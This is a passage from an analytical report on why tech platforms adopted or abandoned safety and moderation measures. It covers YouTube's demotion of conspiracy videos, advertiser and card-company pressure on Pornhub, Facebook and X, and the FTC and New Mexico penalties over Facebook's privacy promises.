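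Conspiracy videos fell from almost 10% of recommendations at their peak in late 2018 to 3% at their low around the start of June 2019. This drop of about 70% is close to YouTube's figure. But the researchers also calculated a share that gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, since more people see those. That share rose again after May 2019, and by early 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

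The researchers suggest that video makers may have learned to evade the classifier, that YouTube may have replaced manual checks with automatic ones, or that it may have relaxed its criteria because engagement fell. They could not tell which explanation was right, and only the last would mean that YouTube had weakened its policy to avoid a cost.

They also found that enforcement depended heavily on the channel. Ten channels that had together supplied more than 20% of conspiracy recommendations saw their share fall to less than 0.5%. The combined share of five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. The system rarely recommended videos on the subjects YouTube had named in its announcement, such as the flat earth, but it still promoted videos about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal in the US government.

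YouTube objected that the study did not reflect how its recommendations work or how people watch. The objection is partly fair, because the researchers collected recommendations without logging in and so saw no personalized ones. But YouTube's use of January 2019 as its own baseline may make the reduction look larger, because recommendations of these videos had just peaked.

A 2019 audit by Suzor of a network of mostly right-wing political channels found an even sharper fall, according to *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020). Buntain and colleagues studied links to YouTube on Twitter and Reddit. After the announcement, sharing of the conspiracy videos that Faddoul and colleagues had identified declined on both sites. But sharing of other videos from conspiracy-oriented channels increased on Reddit, so some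 of the audience may have moved to milder material.

| Source | Measure | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | US watch time of borderline videos from non-subscribed recommendations, January to autumn 2019 | 70% |
| Faddoul and colleagues | Conspiracy share of recommendations, late 2018 to June 2019 | About 70% |
| Faddoul and colleagues | The same share weighted by popularity, January 2019 to early 2020 | 40% |
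| Suzor | Share of recommendations going to the political network, within February 2019 | 95% (from 7.8% to 0.4%) |

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record the videos 1,181 Americans watched, with their consent, and the recommendations YouTube showed them from July to December 2020. They used lists from earlier studies and campaign groups to identify "extremist" channels and "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Only 6% of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 15% watched at least one from an alternative channel.

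Only 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and people who already subscribed to at least one such channel accounted for 85% of the views. Participants rarely followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel when they subscribed to no channel of that type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits, although 3% of participants did it at least once.

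These results support YouTube's claim that it was no longer leading many people to extreme videos. They can't show that the 2019 change was responsible, because Chen and colleagues had no data from before it. Even after the change, almost half of the recommendations people saw while watching an alternative channel were for other alternative videos. The two kinds of channel together accounted for 3.5% of all videos watched, much more than YouTube's "fraction of 1%". Much of this gap probably comes from the definitions, since the researchers counted every video on a listed channel, including the podcaster Joe Rogan's, while YouTube judged videos individually.

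### Why YouTube acted

YouTube's executives say they made the cut because their views changed. They told Thompson that a turning point came in October 2017, when a gunman attacked a concert in Las Vegas and YouTube recommended videos claiming that the attack was staged. By early 2018 they had decided to demote borderline videos. Johanna Wright, a vice president, said people were watching things "that we weren't happy with them watching". The executives had an interest in giving a flattering account. Still, if they made the decision in early 2018, YouTube spent about a year building the system, which is more work than it needed to do for publicity alone.

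Journalists, however, had been criticizing the recommendations throughout this period. BuzzFeed reporters documented the Las Vegas failure, and the announcement followed further reports by BuzzFeed and The Atlantic, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Tries To Reduce Spread of 'Borderline Content,' Misinformation* (2019). Hany Farid, one of the auditors, thinks YouTube acted only when it could no longer withstand public pressure. Advertisers had also withdrawn from YouTube in 2017, which gave it a commercial reason to look safer.

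Fear of the law is a less convincing explanation, because YouTube introduced the change first in the United States, where Section 230 protected it, and the EU's Digital Services Act did not yet exist. American lawmakers were threatening regulation, but YouTube also saw a legal risk in knowing about questionable videos, and the 2019 project required it to pay people to examine them. A former executive told Bloomberg that lawyers had advised staff outside the moderation teams not to search for such videos, because knowing about them could weaken the company's legal position.

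The cost of the change, C, was probably small enough to be covered by a modest gain in R, the revenue YouTube kept by reassuring advertisers and viewers. YouTube wrote in 2021 that "Responsibility is good for business". The change therefore probably wasn't costly self-regulation. This is uncertain because no forecast from 2018 has become public. If YouTube's leaders feared a large loss of viewing at the time, they deserve more credit than the outcome suggests. But YouTube had turned down much the same idea in 2016, so it probably went more than two years without a safeguard it could easily have afforded.

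### Looser moderation from 2024 to 2026

YouTube kept demoting these videos after the initial attention faded, and extended the policy to Britain, Brazil, Germany and other countries. Its rules on removing videos have been less durable. It withdrew its ban on false claims about the 2020 US election, and since January 31, 2025 its rule on false claims of fraud in past elections has covered only three Brazilian presidential elections, according to YouTube.

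In December 2024, YouTube also told moderators to leave up more videos that break its rules if they are in the public interest, a category that includes discussions of elections, race, gender and immigration. Moderators had previously removed such a video if a quarter of it broke the rules, and YouTube raised that threshold to half. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that YouTube did not announce the change. YouTube's training material included a video that falsely claimed Covid vaccines alter people's genes, which staff had left up because they judged that the public interest outweighed the risk of harm.

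A YouTube spokeswoman said the company regularly updates its guidance as public debate changes, and its removals of hateful and abusive videos rose by 22% in the year to early 2025. But the new guidance came weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election and weeks before Meta ended fact-checking in the United States. In September 2025, Alphabet went further and offered creators banned under YouTube's old rules on Covid and election misinformation a chance to return. It made the offer in a letter answering subpoenas from the House Judiciary Committee, according to CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*. Alphabet said it would protect free expression "no matter the political atmosphere", but the timing suggests that the political climate influenced its decisions.

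YouTube could still be demoting the videos it now leaves up. In 2021 it set a goal of keeping views of borderline videos that come from recommendations below 0.5% of all views, but outsiders lack the data to check whether it does.

Outsiders can more easily test YouTube's 2021 rule against running ads on videos that deny the scientific consensus on climate change. Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* describes a 2026 test in which fact-checkers reported 163 French and Spanish videos that carried ads and broke this rule. YouTube did not answer any of the reports, and fewer than 5% of the videos appeared to have lost their ads 72 hours later. The test may understate enforcement, since it left out videos that had already lost their ads and gave YouTube only three days to act. But YouTube keeps 45% of the net ad revenue, so it was still making money from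 videos that should have carried no ads under its own rule.

YouTube has been stricter with mass-produced AI videos. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing surveys that ask viewers to identify such videos. These channels were popular, but removing them is unlikely to lead to a congressional subpoena.

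## Pressure from advertisers and payment companies: Pornhub, Facebook and X

YouTube may have cut its recommendations of conspiracy videos partly to reassure advertisers. Other platforms have faced much more direct pressure, including advertiser boycotts and card companies' refusal to handle payments. Such pressure raises R, the revenue a platform would lose by failing to act, so it can work even where Section 230 keeps the expected legal penalty low.

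The size of the threat depends on how much revenue the partners can remove, how fast they can do it, and how much of it the platform can replace. If they supply a share s of revenue and the platform can replace a fraction r of it, it loses

s × (1 − r)

If partners who supply 20% of a platform's revenue leave, and other customers make up half of that revenue, the platform loses 10% of its revenue. How quickly the partners leave also matters, because a platform that loses them slowly has more time to find new ones.

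### Pornhub's removal of unverified videos

Until December 2020, people could upload videos to Pornhub, the largest pornography site, without verifying their identity. On December 4, the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof reported that the site hosted videos of rape and child abuse. Visa and Mastercard said they would investigate. Pornhub then announced that it would accept uploads only from verified users, restrict downloads and strengthen moderation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pornhub has just removed the majority of its videos* (2020).

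Visa and Mastercard blocked card payments on Pornhub on December 10, 2020 (Associated Press, *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub*, 2020). Mastercard said it had confirmed illegal material on the site, according to the Evening Express. Discover, a smaller card company, also withdrew.

On December 14, Pornhub suspended all existing videos except those from its content partners and from verified performers in its Model Program. BuzzFeed News reported that the number of videos a visitor could find fell 79%, from 13.5 million on Sunday night to 2.9 million by Monday afternoon. The site's public counter was erratic that day, and Input reported that it briefly rose from 4.7 million to 7.2 million in the morning. Pornhub said it had suspended the videos pending review, and DIGIT found no sign at the time that it had permanently deleted them.

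The order of events suggests that the card companies caused the mass removal, since Pornhub's first response to the column left the old videos up. The companies deserve less credit for the new upload rules. Pornhub announced those two days before the companies withdrew, although it already knew they were investigating. Kristof's reporting prompted both the removal and the new rules.

Card payments did not resume after Pornhub removed the videos. Visa was still refusing payments on the site in August 2022, when Visa and Mastercard also stopped handling payments for advertising there. A federal judge had just declined to dismiss Visa from a lawsuit by a woman who said that Pornhub had profited from a sexual video of her at 13. Legal pressure therefore still played a part, but it affected Pornhub indirectly, through a payment company that feared being held liable itself.

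Pornhub evidently kept most of its visitors after losing most of its videos, perhaps because a small share of videos attracts most of the views. In December 2023, the European Commission classed it as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### The boycotts of YouTube in 2017 and Facebook in 2020

In March 2017, large advertisers including AT&T and Johnson & Johnson suspended their ads on YouTube after The Times of London reported that ads were running beside extremist videos. The next month, YouTube stopped placing ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. In January 2018, it raised the threshold to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. YouTube said 99% of the channels affected by the second change had earned less than $100 in the previous year, so YouTube gave up very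 little revenue.

These rules addressed advertisers' complaints about where their ads appeared. They did not stop YouTube from recommending extremist or conspiracy videos that carried no ads, and YouTube did not begin to reduce those recommendations until 2019.

The boycott of Facebook had a broader aim, which was to change the company's policies on hate speech. Civil rights groups had failed to persuade the company to do this, so they asked advertisers to stop buying ads for July 2020 (Fortune, 2020). More than 1,000 of Facebook's more than 9 million advertisers publicly joined (Hsu and Lutz, 2020).

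According to Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020), Facebook's finance chief said the company's 100 largest advertisers had supplied about 16% of its revenue in the previous quarter. Search Engine Land's *Did the Facebook Ads boycott actually work?* gives an outside estimate of only 6%, but Facebook presumably knew its own sales better. Many of the 100 did not join the boycott. Hsu and Lutz report that the group's spending was down 12% in July, to $221.4 million. That dollar figure probably omits much of the spending, since 16% of Facebook's revenue was about $1 billion a month. But if the percentage is right, the largest advertisers' cuts reduced Facebook's revenue by about 2% for one month.

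Facebook could replace part of that lost revenue by selling the ad space to the next bidder. In the invented auction in the section on scam ads, the next bidder paid $8 for space that would otherwise have sold for $10, so r is 80%. At that ratio, Facebook would lose only about 3% of its revenue if all 100 of its largest advertisers left permanently.

Organizers would therefore need to recruit many small advertisers, which is difficult. A local shop has little reputation to protect from a national controversy, and it may have no good alternative to Facebook. A digital agency in Kansas told the New York Times that its small and midsize clients were struggling to decide whether they could reach enough customers without Facebook (reprinted in the Deccan Herald).

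Zuckerberg reportedly told employees that the advertisers would be back "soon enough". Facebook's ad revenue in the first three weeks of July was 10% higher than a year earlier. Total revenue grew by 22% in the third quarter, to $21.5 billion, and by 33% in the fourth, to $28.1 billion. The boycott may still have cost Facebook money, because the pandemic was pushing businesses to sell online, and Adweek credits this with offsetting any loss. A 2% loss for one month is also less than 1% of a quarter's revenue, too little to notice in these figures.

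The boycott may still have influenced Facebook by damaging its reputation. In October 2020 the company banned Holocaust denial and the QAnon conspiracy movement, both of which fell within the campaign's demands. But a presidential election was weeks away, which gave Facebook another reason to act.

### X's losses after 2022

Twitter was far more exposed to pressure from advertisers than Facebook. Advertising made up about 90% of its revenue in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Due to Musk's Loose Talk... X Advertising Revenue Halved*, and much of that advertising came from large brands. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, cut thousands of jobs and later renamed it X. X told Australia's online safety regulator that by May 2023 it had cut its trust and safety staff by about 1,200, or 30%, and its safety engineers by 80%.

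Advertisers left X quickly. Its quarterly ad revenue fell from more than $1 billion in 2022 to a little over $600 million in 2023, Fortune (2023) reported. Annual ad revenue fell by another $595 million in 2024, which SpaceX, X's present owner, attributes to "the loss of advertising partners" in its *S-1/A*, a filing for investors. In Britain, X's revenue dropped from $282.9 million in 2022 to $39.8 million in 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that the British subsidiary, in its accounts, attributed the drop to large brands' concerns about content moderation and brand safety (keeping ads away from material that could embarrass the advertiser).

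X's ad revenue has not recovered much since. It rose by $116 million in 2025, then fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. SpaceX blames that fall on a rebuild of its ad system, although X was also criticized that winter over sexualized images made by its chatbot, Grok. In the second quarter of 2026, X sold $367 million of advertising, 66% less than in the same quarter of 2022, according to Engadget's *We just got our first real look* (2026). X's advertising chief said in January that 97 of its top 100 advertisers had returned. If so, many of them must be spending much less than before, or X must have lost many smaller advertisers.

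| Episode | Revenue the partners could remove | Speed | Platform's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub, 2020 | Most card payments, but not ad revenue at first | Immediately | Suspended about 10.6 million videos within four days |
| Facebook, 2020 | At most 16% from the top 100 advertisers, much of it replaceable | One month | Waited for advertisers to return |
| X, from 2022 | About 90% | About 40% of ad revenue gone within a year | Kept its looser moderation and sued advertisers |

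X had a much stronger financial reason than Facebook to give in to advertisers, but in November 2023 Musk accused them of blackmail. This is the clearest case so far in which V, the value leaders place on a measure for its own sake, appears to have been negative.

A rough calculation supports this. If each of the 1,200 people X cut from trust and safety cost $150,000 a year, keeping them would have cost $180 million a year (C). X's ad revenue was at least $1.5 billion lower in 2023 than in 2022. Suppose only a fifth of that fall came from weaker moderation and the risk of fines was negligible. Keeping the staff would then have preserved $300 million in revenue, a net gain of $120 million. An owner who understood this and still cut them must have valued having less moderation at more than $120 million a year.

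Moderation was not the only reason advertisers left X. Musk had also overhauled the blue checkmarks that identified verified accounts and publicly insulted advertisers. He may have hoped to replace them with subscribers, but X's subscription revenue grew by only $157 million in 2024, about a quarter of that year's fall in advertising revenue. He may not have known at first how much he would lose, but he kept the moderation policy after 2023, when the losses were obvious. He had long said he wanted more free speech on the site, and he seems to have been willing to lose money for it.

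Musk could also afford the losses. He had a fortune from other companies and had taken Twitter private, whereas a board answerable to outside shareholders would have found such losses harder to accept. X now belongs to SpaceX, which in the second quarter of 2026 got only about 5% of its roughly $7.5 billion in revenue from advertising on X. Advertisers therefore have much less influence over X's owner than they had in 2022.

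### The suit against GARM and the EU fine

X also tried to make it harder for advertisers to act together. In August 2024 it sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members, alleging a "massive advertiser boycott" that had cost it billions of dollars, the Associated Press (2024) reported. The suit focused on the federation's Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which had developed shared standards for keeping ads away from harmful material. GARM shut down two days later because it could not afford to fight the case, according to Webster (2024).

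In March 2026, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's suit because X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers, even if it had lost revenue or had to cut its prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). X still got much of what it wanted. In July the two sides settled, and the federation said it would not revive GARM or create a similar program, according to Sriram (2026), in *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*.

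American regulators went further in April 2026, when the FTC, which enforces US competition law, accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding since 2018 on common brand safety standards that cut off revenue to sites labeled as misinformation. The three agencies agreed to orders, since approved by a court, that bar such agreements. Omnicom and IPG are under a similar order. Havas, the last of the six largest agency groups, settled in June, according to MediaPost's *FTC* (2026). An individual company can still stop advertising on X, but organizing others to do so will be harder, which lowers R for every platform that depends on large brands.

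In December 2025 the European Commission also fined X €120 million (about $140 million), the first fine it had imposed under the Digital Services Act. It found that X's paid checkmarks misled users, that its public archive of ads was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). The fine was not for how X moderates posts. Between 2022 and 2024, X's annual advertising revenue fell by roughly 15 times the amount of the fine.

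X appealed but also submitted a plan to comply, which the Commission approved in July 2026 (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). X may have conceded more to the Commission than to advertisers because the Commission asked for less. X could fix all three problems without removing any posts. In September the US Justice Department backed X's appeal, the department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The Commission said it was ready to defend the fine in court.

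### Should business partners have this power?

The main objection to relying on business partners is that nobody elected them and they can suppress lawful material. A website that loses its card payments has no right to the kind of hearing a court would give it. Pornhub removed more than 10 million videos because it had not verified their uploaders, and nobody knows how many were illegal. Verified performers kept their videos but lost the income from customers who paid by card. Some campaigners also wanted more than the removal of abuse. Christianity Today's *Pornhub Removes Majority of Videos in a Victory for Exodus Cry* (2020) describes how the result was celebrated by a ministry that had fought to take down the whole site.

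Pressure from financial companies can also affect lawful material. OnlyFans briefly banned pornography in 2021, and its founder blamed banks, although most of the material was lawful. The company reversed the ban after saying it had secured the banks' support.

The FTC similarly argues that the advertising agencies' shared standards discriminated against disfavored political views. The agencies settled, so no court has tested this argument at trial. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, is asking an appeals court to block a condition the FTC placed on Omnicom's merger with IPG. Its lawyer argued that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). A company's choice not to fund a website is arguably also speech.

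The objection seems stronger against card companies than against advertisers. A website that loses an advertiser can sell the space to another, as Facebook did, and leave the material online. It has few substitutes for Visa and Mastercard, so their decisions can work almost like a law. That is also why the card companies got results from Pornhub in four days, while a month-long boycott by more than a thousand advertisers barely affected Facebook's revenue.

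## Facebook's privacy promises and the penalties of 2019 and 2026

Visa and Mastercard cut off Pornhub within a week of a newspaper column, but legal penalties against Facebook in the United States took years. In 2012 the company promised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it would not mislead users about who could get their data. It first paid the FTC a penalty over that promise in 2019, and a New Mexico court imposed a far larger penalty in October 2026.

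### How outside apps collected data on users' friends

In 2007 Facebook began letting other companies build apps, such as games and quizzes, that ran on its site. Someone who installed an app gave its developer parts of their profile. The developer could also request data about that person's friends, such as their birthdays, locations and the pages they liked. Facebook did not ask the friends for permission, and they could block the sharing only on a separate page of app settings.

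In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their information. Users could restrict a post to "Friends Only", but apps that their friends used could still access it. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had charged developers for a "Verified Apps" badge without checking those apps any more carefully than others.

Facebook settled, and the order became final in August 2012. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting how far it shared users' data, and required a privacy program with outside audits every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid nothing, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. But the settlement turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty, because the FTC can fine a company that breaks an order, at that time by up to $16,000 per violation.

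Apps continued to collect friends' data. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had placed a warning about this on its main privacy page, then removed it about four months after the order became final. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this collection, but it gave existing apps another year. According to the FTC, some companies kept their access until 2018. The FTC also alleged that how strictly Facebook enforced its rules against a developer often depended on its financial interest in that developer.

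### Cambridge Analytica and the promised investigation

Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used this access to friends' data in 2014. About 270,000 people installed his personality quiz, which collected data from up to 87 million profiles, including those of their friends, or about 320 per participant. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook's rules allowed him to collect the friends' data but not to pass it on.

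Facebook learned of this from a Guardian article in December 2015. It removed the quiz and got written assurances that the data would be deleted, but did not tell the people affected. *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg later cut a reference to Cambridge Analytica from his draft remarks for a 2017 video.

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica still had some of the data. Zuckerberg promised to investigate every app that had been able to collect large amounts of data before the 2014 change, and to tell users whose data had been misused. Facebook did investigate, and by September 2019 it had suspended tens of thousands of apps. But Judge Francis Mathew found in the New Mexico case that it had told users about only two apps out of thousands (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too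 powerful'*).

Facebook's lawyers replied that New Mexico had found only one other data breach after five years of gathering evidence (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). Their point matters because Facebook could suspend an app without evidence of misuse. Kint writes that an internal report, which Meta fought to keep sealed, showed that tens of thousands of developers linked to countries including China, Russia and Iran had access to user data. This is evidence of a large risk, but it does not show how often developers misused that access.

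### The FTC's $5 billion penalty

In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order, by far the largest privacy penalty that any regulator had imposed. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing. It also agreed to

- set up a privacy committee of independent directors,
- review the privacy risks of new products, including those of Instagram and WhatsApp, before launching them,
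- cut off developers who would not certify that they followed its rules, and
- have Zuckerberg personally certify compliance every quarter, with possible criminal penalties for a false statement.

On the same day, Facebook paid $100 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the risk of data misuse.

The FTC approved the settlement by a vote of 3 to 2. Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenting commissioners, argued that it left Facebook's incentives unchanged. The order let the company keep deciding how much data to collect for targeting ads, as long as it documented its reasons. Chopra also objected that the deal shielded executives from liability. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, would have preferred to take Facebook and Zuckerberg to court.

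The majority replied that $5 billion was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and probably more than a judge would have awarded after years of litigation. They also thought the FTC had no authority to rewrite the company's business model. These points are compatible with Chopra's, because the majority may have obtained as much as the law allowed and still too little to change what was profitable.

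When newspapers reported the vote on July 12, Facebook's shares rose 1.8%, which added about $10 billion to its market value, or twice the penalty. Facebook had warned investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the rise doesn't show that the penalty cost nothing. Investors were probably relieved that the FTC had not demanded more, including deeper changes to the business.

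Disputes over Facebook's promises continued after the order. In 2018 the company had said that apps would lose access to a person's data if that person had not used them for 90 days. In 2020 it disclosed that about 5,000 developers had continued to receive some of this data, and said it had fixed the problem. Facebook reported this failure itself, which is some evidence that the new controls were working. But in 2023 the FTC cited the same failure when it accused Meta of not fully complying with the order and proposed stricter terms. Meta called the proposal a political stunt.

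Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, made more serious allegations in a September 2025 lawsuit. He said that about 1,500 engineers could access users' data, including contact details and profile photos, without leaving a record that would reveal theft. He also said that hackers were taking over more than 100,000 accounts a day, and that managers had rejected his fixes and then retaliated against him. If he is right about the engineers' access, Meta may have violated the 2019 settlement.

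Meta denied the claims and said it had fired Baig for poor performance. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which first considered his retaliation complaint, dismissed it. That decision counts against his account of why he lost his job, but the agency had no reason to decide whether WhatsApp's data was secure. Baig was well placed to know about security, but he has a personal stake in the case, so his claims need support from documents or other witnesses.

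### How New Mexico reached $25 billion

New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021 and took the case to trial in September 2026, after nearly every other state had settled. Kint reports that 46 states and two territories accepted a total of $459 million for their Cambridge Analytica claims as part of the August settlement over teenagers.

On September 25, the jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Facebook and its executives were willfully deceptive (Hendrix, 2026, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*). Nine of them concerned the response to Cambridge Analytica, and the others included claims about privacy, hate speech and misinformation. But Schuettler reports that the jurors found the state had not proved that Facebook lied about removing harmful content, such as misinformation about Covid.

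New Mexico law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation. The jury counted a separate violation for each person in the state who might have seen each false statement. For statements in major news outlets, it used 2.1 million people, roughly the state's population. For statements in Facebook's own channels, such as executives' posts and earnings calls, it used an estimate of the number of Facebook users in the state.

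| Where the statement appeared | Statements | People counted for each | Violations | Share of the $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major news outlets | 11 | 2,100,000 | 23,100,000 | $13.2 billion |
| Facebook's own channels | 15 | 1,386,648 | 20,799,720 | $11.8 billion |
| Total | 26 | | 43,899,720 | $25 billion |

The jury also found five violations of a ban on "unconscionable" practices, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). Some reports include these five in the total, giving 43,899,725 violations.

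At $5,000 each, the violations came to $219.5 billion, more than Meta's entire revenue for 2025. On October 21, Judge Mathew ruled that the law would justify that sum, but he reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for at most $3.45 billion. Mathew found that Facebook continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it couldn't keep them. Hendricks reports that Mathew also quoted an email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it".

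Meta says it will appeal, and the method of counting violations is an obvious target. Every Facebook user in the state counted as 26 violations, and everyone else, including infants, as 11. In *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman questioned how many times the same company can dupe one person. Another law professor, Peter Ormerod, thought the most vulnerable point was the lack of proof that any particular person saw the statements or relied on them.

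How much Meta would save depends on how an appeals court would count violations if it rejected the jury's method. Five million violations at $5,000 each would support a $25 billion penalty, so the court could discard almost 89% of the jury's count and the penalty would still be within the legal limit. If the court allowed only one violation per resident, the maximum would fall to $10.5 billion. If it allowed only one per Facebook user, the maximum would be $6.9 billion. If it required proof that individuals had seen the statements, little of the penalty might remain, because the jury made no such finding. Meta also argues that the penalty violates the constitutional limits on excessive fines.

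Rijo reports that Meta has not disclosed how much it has set aside for the case and may have to post a bond during the appeal. Mathew has yet to decide whether to order changes to the company's conduct, such as accepting the independent monitor that New Mexico wants.

The state's lawyers had argued that only a sum large enough to affect Meta's share price would change the company's behavior, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). After the order, the shares were up 2%. They rose by as much as 7% after Meta published strong quarterly revenue later that day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). The revenue figures make the second rise hard to interpret, but investors evidently did not treat the penalty as a disaster. Many probably expect Meta to pay much less than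 $25 billion.

### What a penalty is worth when it arrives eight years late

Suppose that Facebook's leaders had known in 2018 that breaking their promises would cost $25 billion in 2026. Money due later matters less than money due now, because a company can invest it in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the penalty would have been worth

$25 billion ÷ 1.10⁸ ≈ $11.7 billion

in 2018. That is still about half of Facebook's profit for that year. But the leaders could not have known that they would lose, so the expected penalty is smaller again. If they had seen a one in ten chance that a state would sue and win such an order, and an even chance that it would survive appeal, the expected penalty would have been about $580 million.

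Those probabilities are invented, and they are probably too high for 2018, when hardly anyone would have predicted a penalty this large from a state of two million people. New Mexico's award is 54 times what the 48 other states and territories accepted in total. Some of the people who made the decisions may also have put less weight on the future than the company did. Sheryl Sandberg, who made several of the statements, stepped down as chief operating officer in 2022, four years before the verdict.

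The eight years before the judgment weakened the penalty far more than an appeal would, because the $25 billion now grows by 15% a year until Meta pays. If the appeal takes four years and the interest does not compound, Meta would owe $40 billion in 2030. Discounted back to 2018 at 10% a year, that is about $12.7 billion, slightly more than if it had paid at once. So Meta gains nothing by prolonging an appeal that it expects to lose.

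The New Mexico order will have more effect on companies' future decisions, since they can no longer assume that a state will settle for a few million dollars. Much of that effect will disappear if the courts cut the order to a small fraction of its original amount.

### Liability for what a company says

The New Mexico jury penalized Facebook for making false statements about giving apps people's data and leaving hate speech online, not for doing either. This is partly because Section 230 does not protect a platform's own claims about how it handles users' posts.

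A company can avoid liability under this kind of law by keeping its promises, but promising less is usually cheaper. At $570 per violation, each deceptive statement in a major news outlet cost Meta about $1.2 billion, and each one in its own channels cost about $790 million. Penalties this large give company lawyers good reason to delete specific commitments from speeches and blog posts.

Facebook made its 2018 promises to calm users and members of Congress who were demanding answers, so saying nothing would also have hurt the company. But a vaguer promise might have calmed them almost as well. If Zuckerberg had said only that Facebook would look into suspicious apps, without promising to tell the people affected, users would have been no better informed and New Mexico would have had a weaker case.

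## What the platform cases have in common and where they differ

Regulators could not check for themselves whether Facebook was keeping its privacy promises, and they took years to penalize it. The card companies acted within a week against Pornhub, where anyone could see that the site hosted unverified videos. The table compares one measure from each of the six cases on how easily outsiders could see what the company was doing, and on other factors that might explain why a company accepted or refused the cost of a safety measure.

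| Measure | Cost to the company | Who could see non-compliance | External sanction | What the company did | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: demoting objectionable posts | Fewer visits (size unpublished) | Staff, until documents leaked | None for ranking, but a risk of political retaliation for acting | Adopted a weaker version that cost no visits | Election measures mostly lasted months; demotion of misinformation ended in 2025 |
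| Meta: verifying all advertisers | Up to 4.8% of revenue, plus $2 billion | Anyone could find single scam ads, but only Meta could count them | $180,000 per unverified scam ad in Taiwan; little in most countries | Complied in Taiwan, canceled a worldwide plan, set a 90% target in 2026 | Yes in Taiwan; too early elsewhere |
| Instagram: hiding likes | About 1% of Instagram's revenue in a test | Anyone | Two verdicts, then a settlement of up to $17.2 billion | Optional in 2021, default for teenagers under the settlement | Too early to tell; most terms run for ten years |
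| YouTube: recommending fewer conspiracy videos | At most about 1% of watch time | Outside researchers, in part | None, but pressure from journalists and advertisers | Cut viewing from these recommendations by 70%, by its own count | Apparently, with a partial rebound by early 2020 |
| Pornhub: removing unverified videos | Unknown, but 79% of videos disappeared | Any visitor | Loss of most card payments | Suspended about 10.6 million videos | No known reversal |
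| Facebook: policing outside apps | Never published | Facebook and app developers | $5 billion in 2019; $25 billion in 2026, which Meta plans to appeal | Suspended tens of thousands of apps but told users about only two | Partly; about 5,000 developers kept access they should have lost |

### Four patterns and their exceptions

Platforms often chose the version of a fix that didn't hurt their business. Facebook demoted objectionable posts only as far as it could without losing visits, and Instagram made most of its early safeguards for teenagers optional. But Facebook also accepted a real loss of viewing time when it showed fewer viral videos, and Meta gave up revenue during its crackdown on Chinese advertisers. Companies are likely to refuse changes that would seriously hurt their business, but they don't always make changes that wouldn't. Facebook took more than a year to stop giving extra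 weight to angry reactions, a change that turned out not to reduce activity.

Most of the expensive measures were temporary or local. Facebook dropped most of its emergency election measures within months, and Meta verified every advertiser only in a few markets that required it. YouTube extended its demotion of conspiracy videos to other countries, and Google verified advertisers almost everywhere, but these exceptions don't seem to have cost much. Instagram's private accounts for all teenagers are a better exception, if the growth team was right that the company would lose users as a result.

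Local compliance can also create pressure for wider rules. According to Carrier Management (2025), staff warned in briefing notes prepared for Zuckerberg that regulators would probably also crack down in the countries where the ads blocked in Taiwan were shown instead. It is unclear whether he saw the notes.

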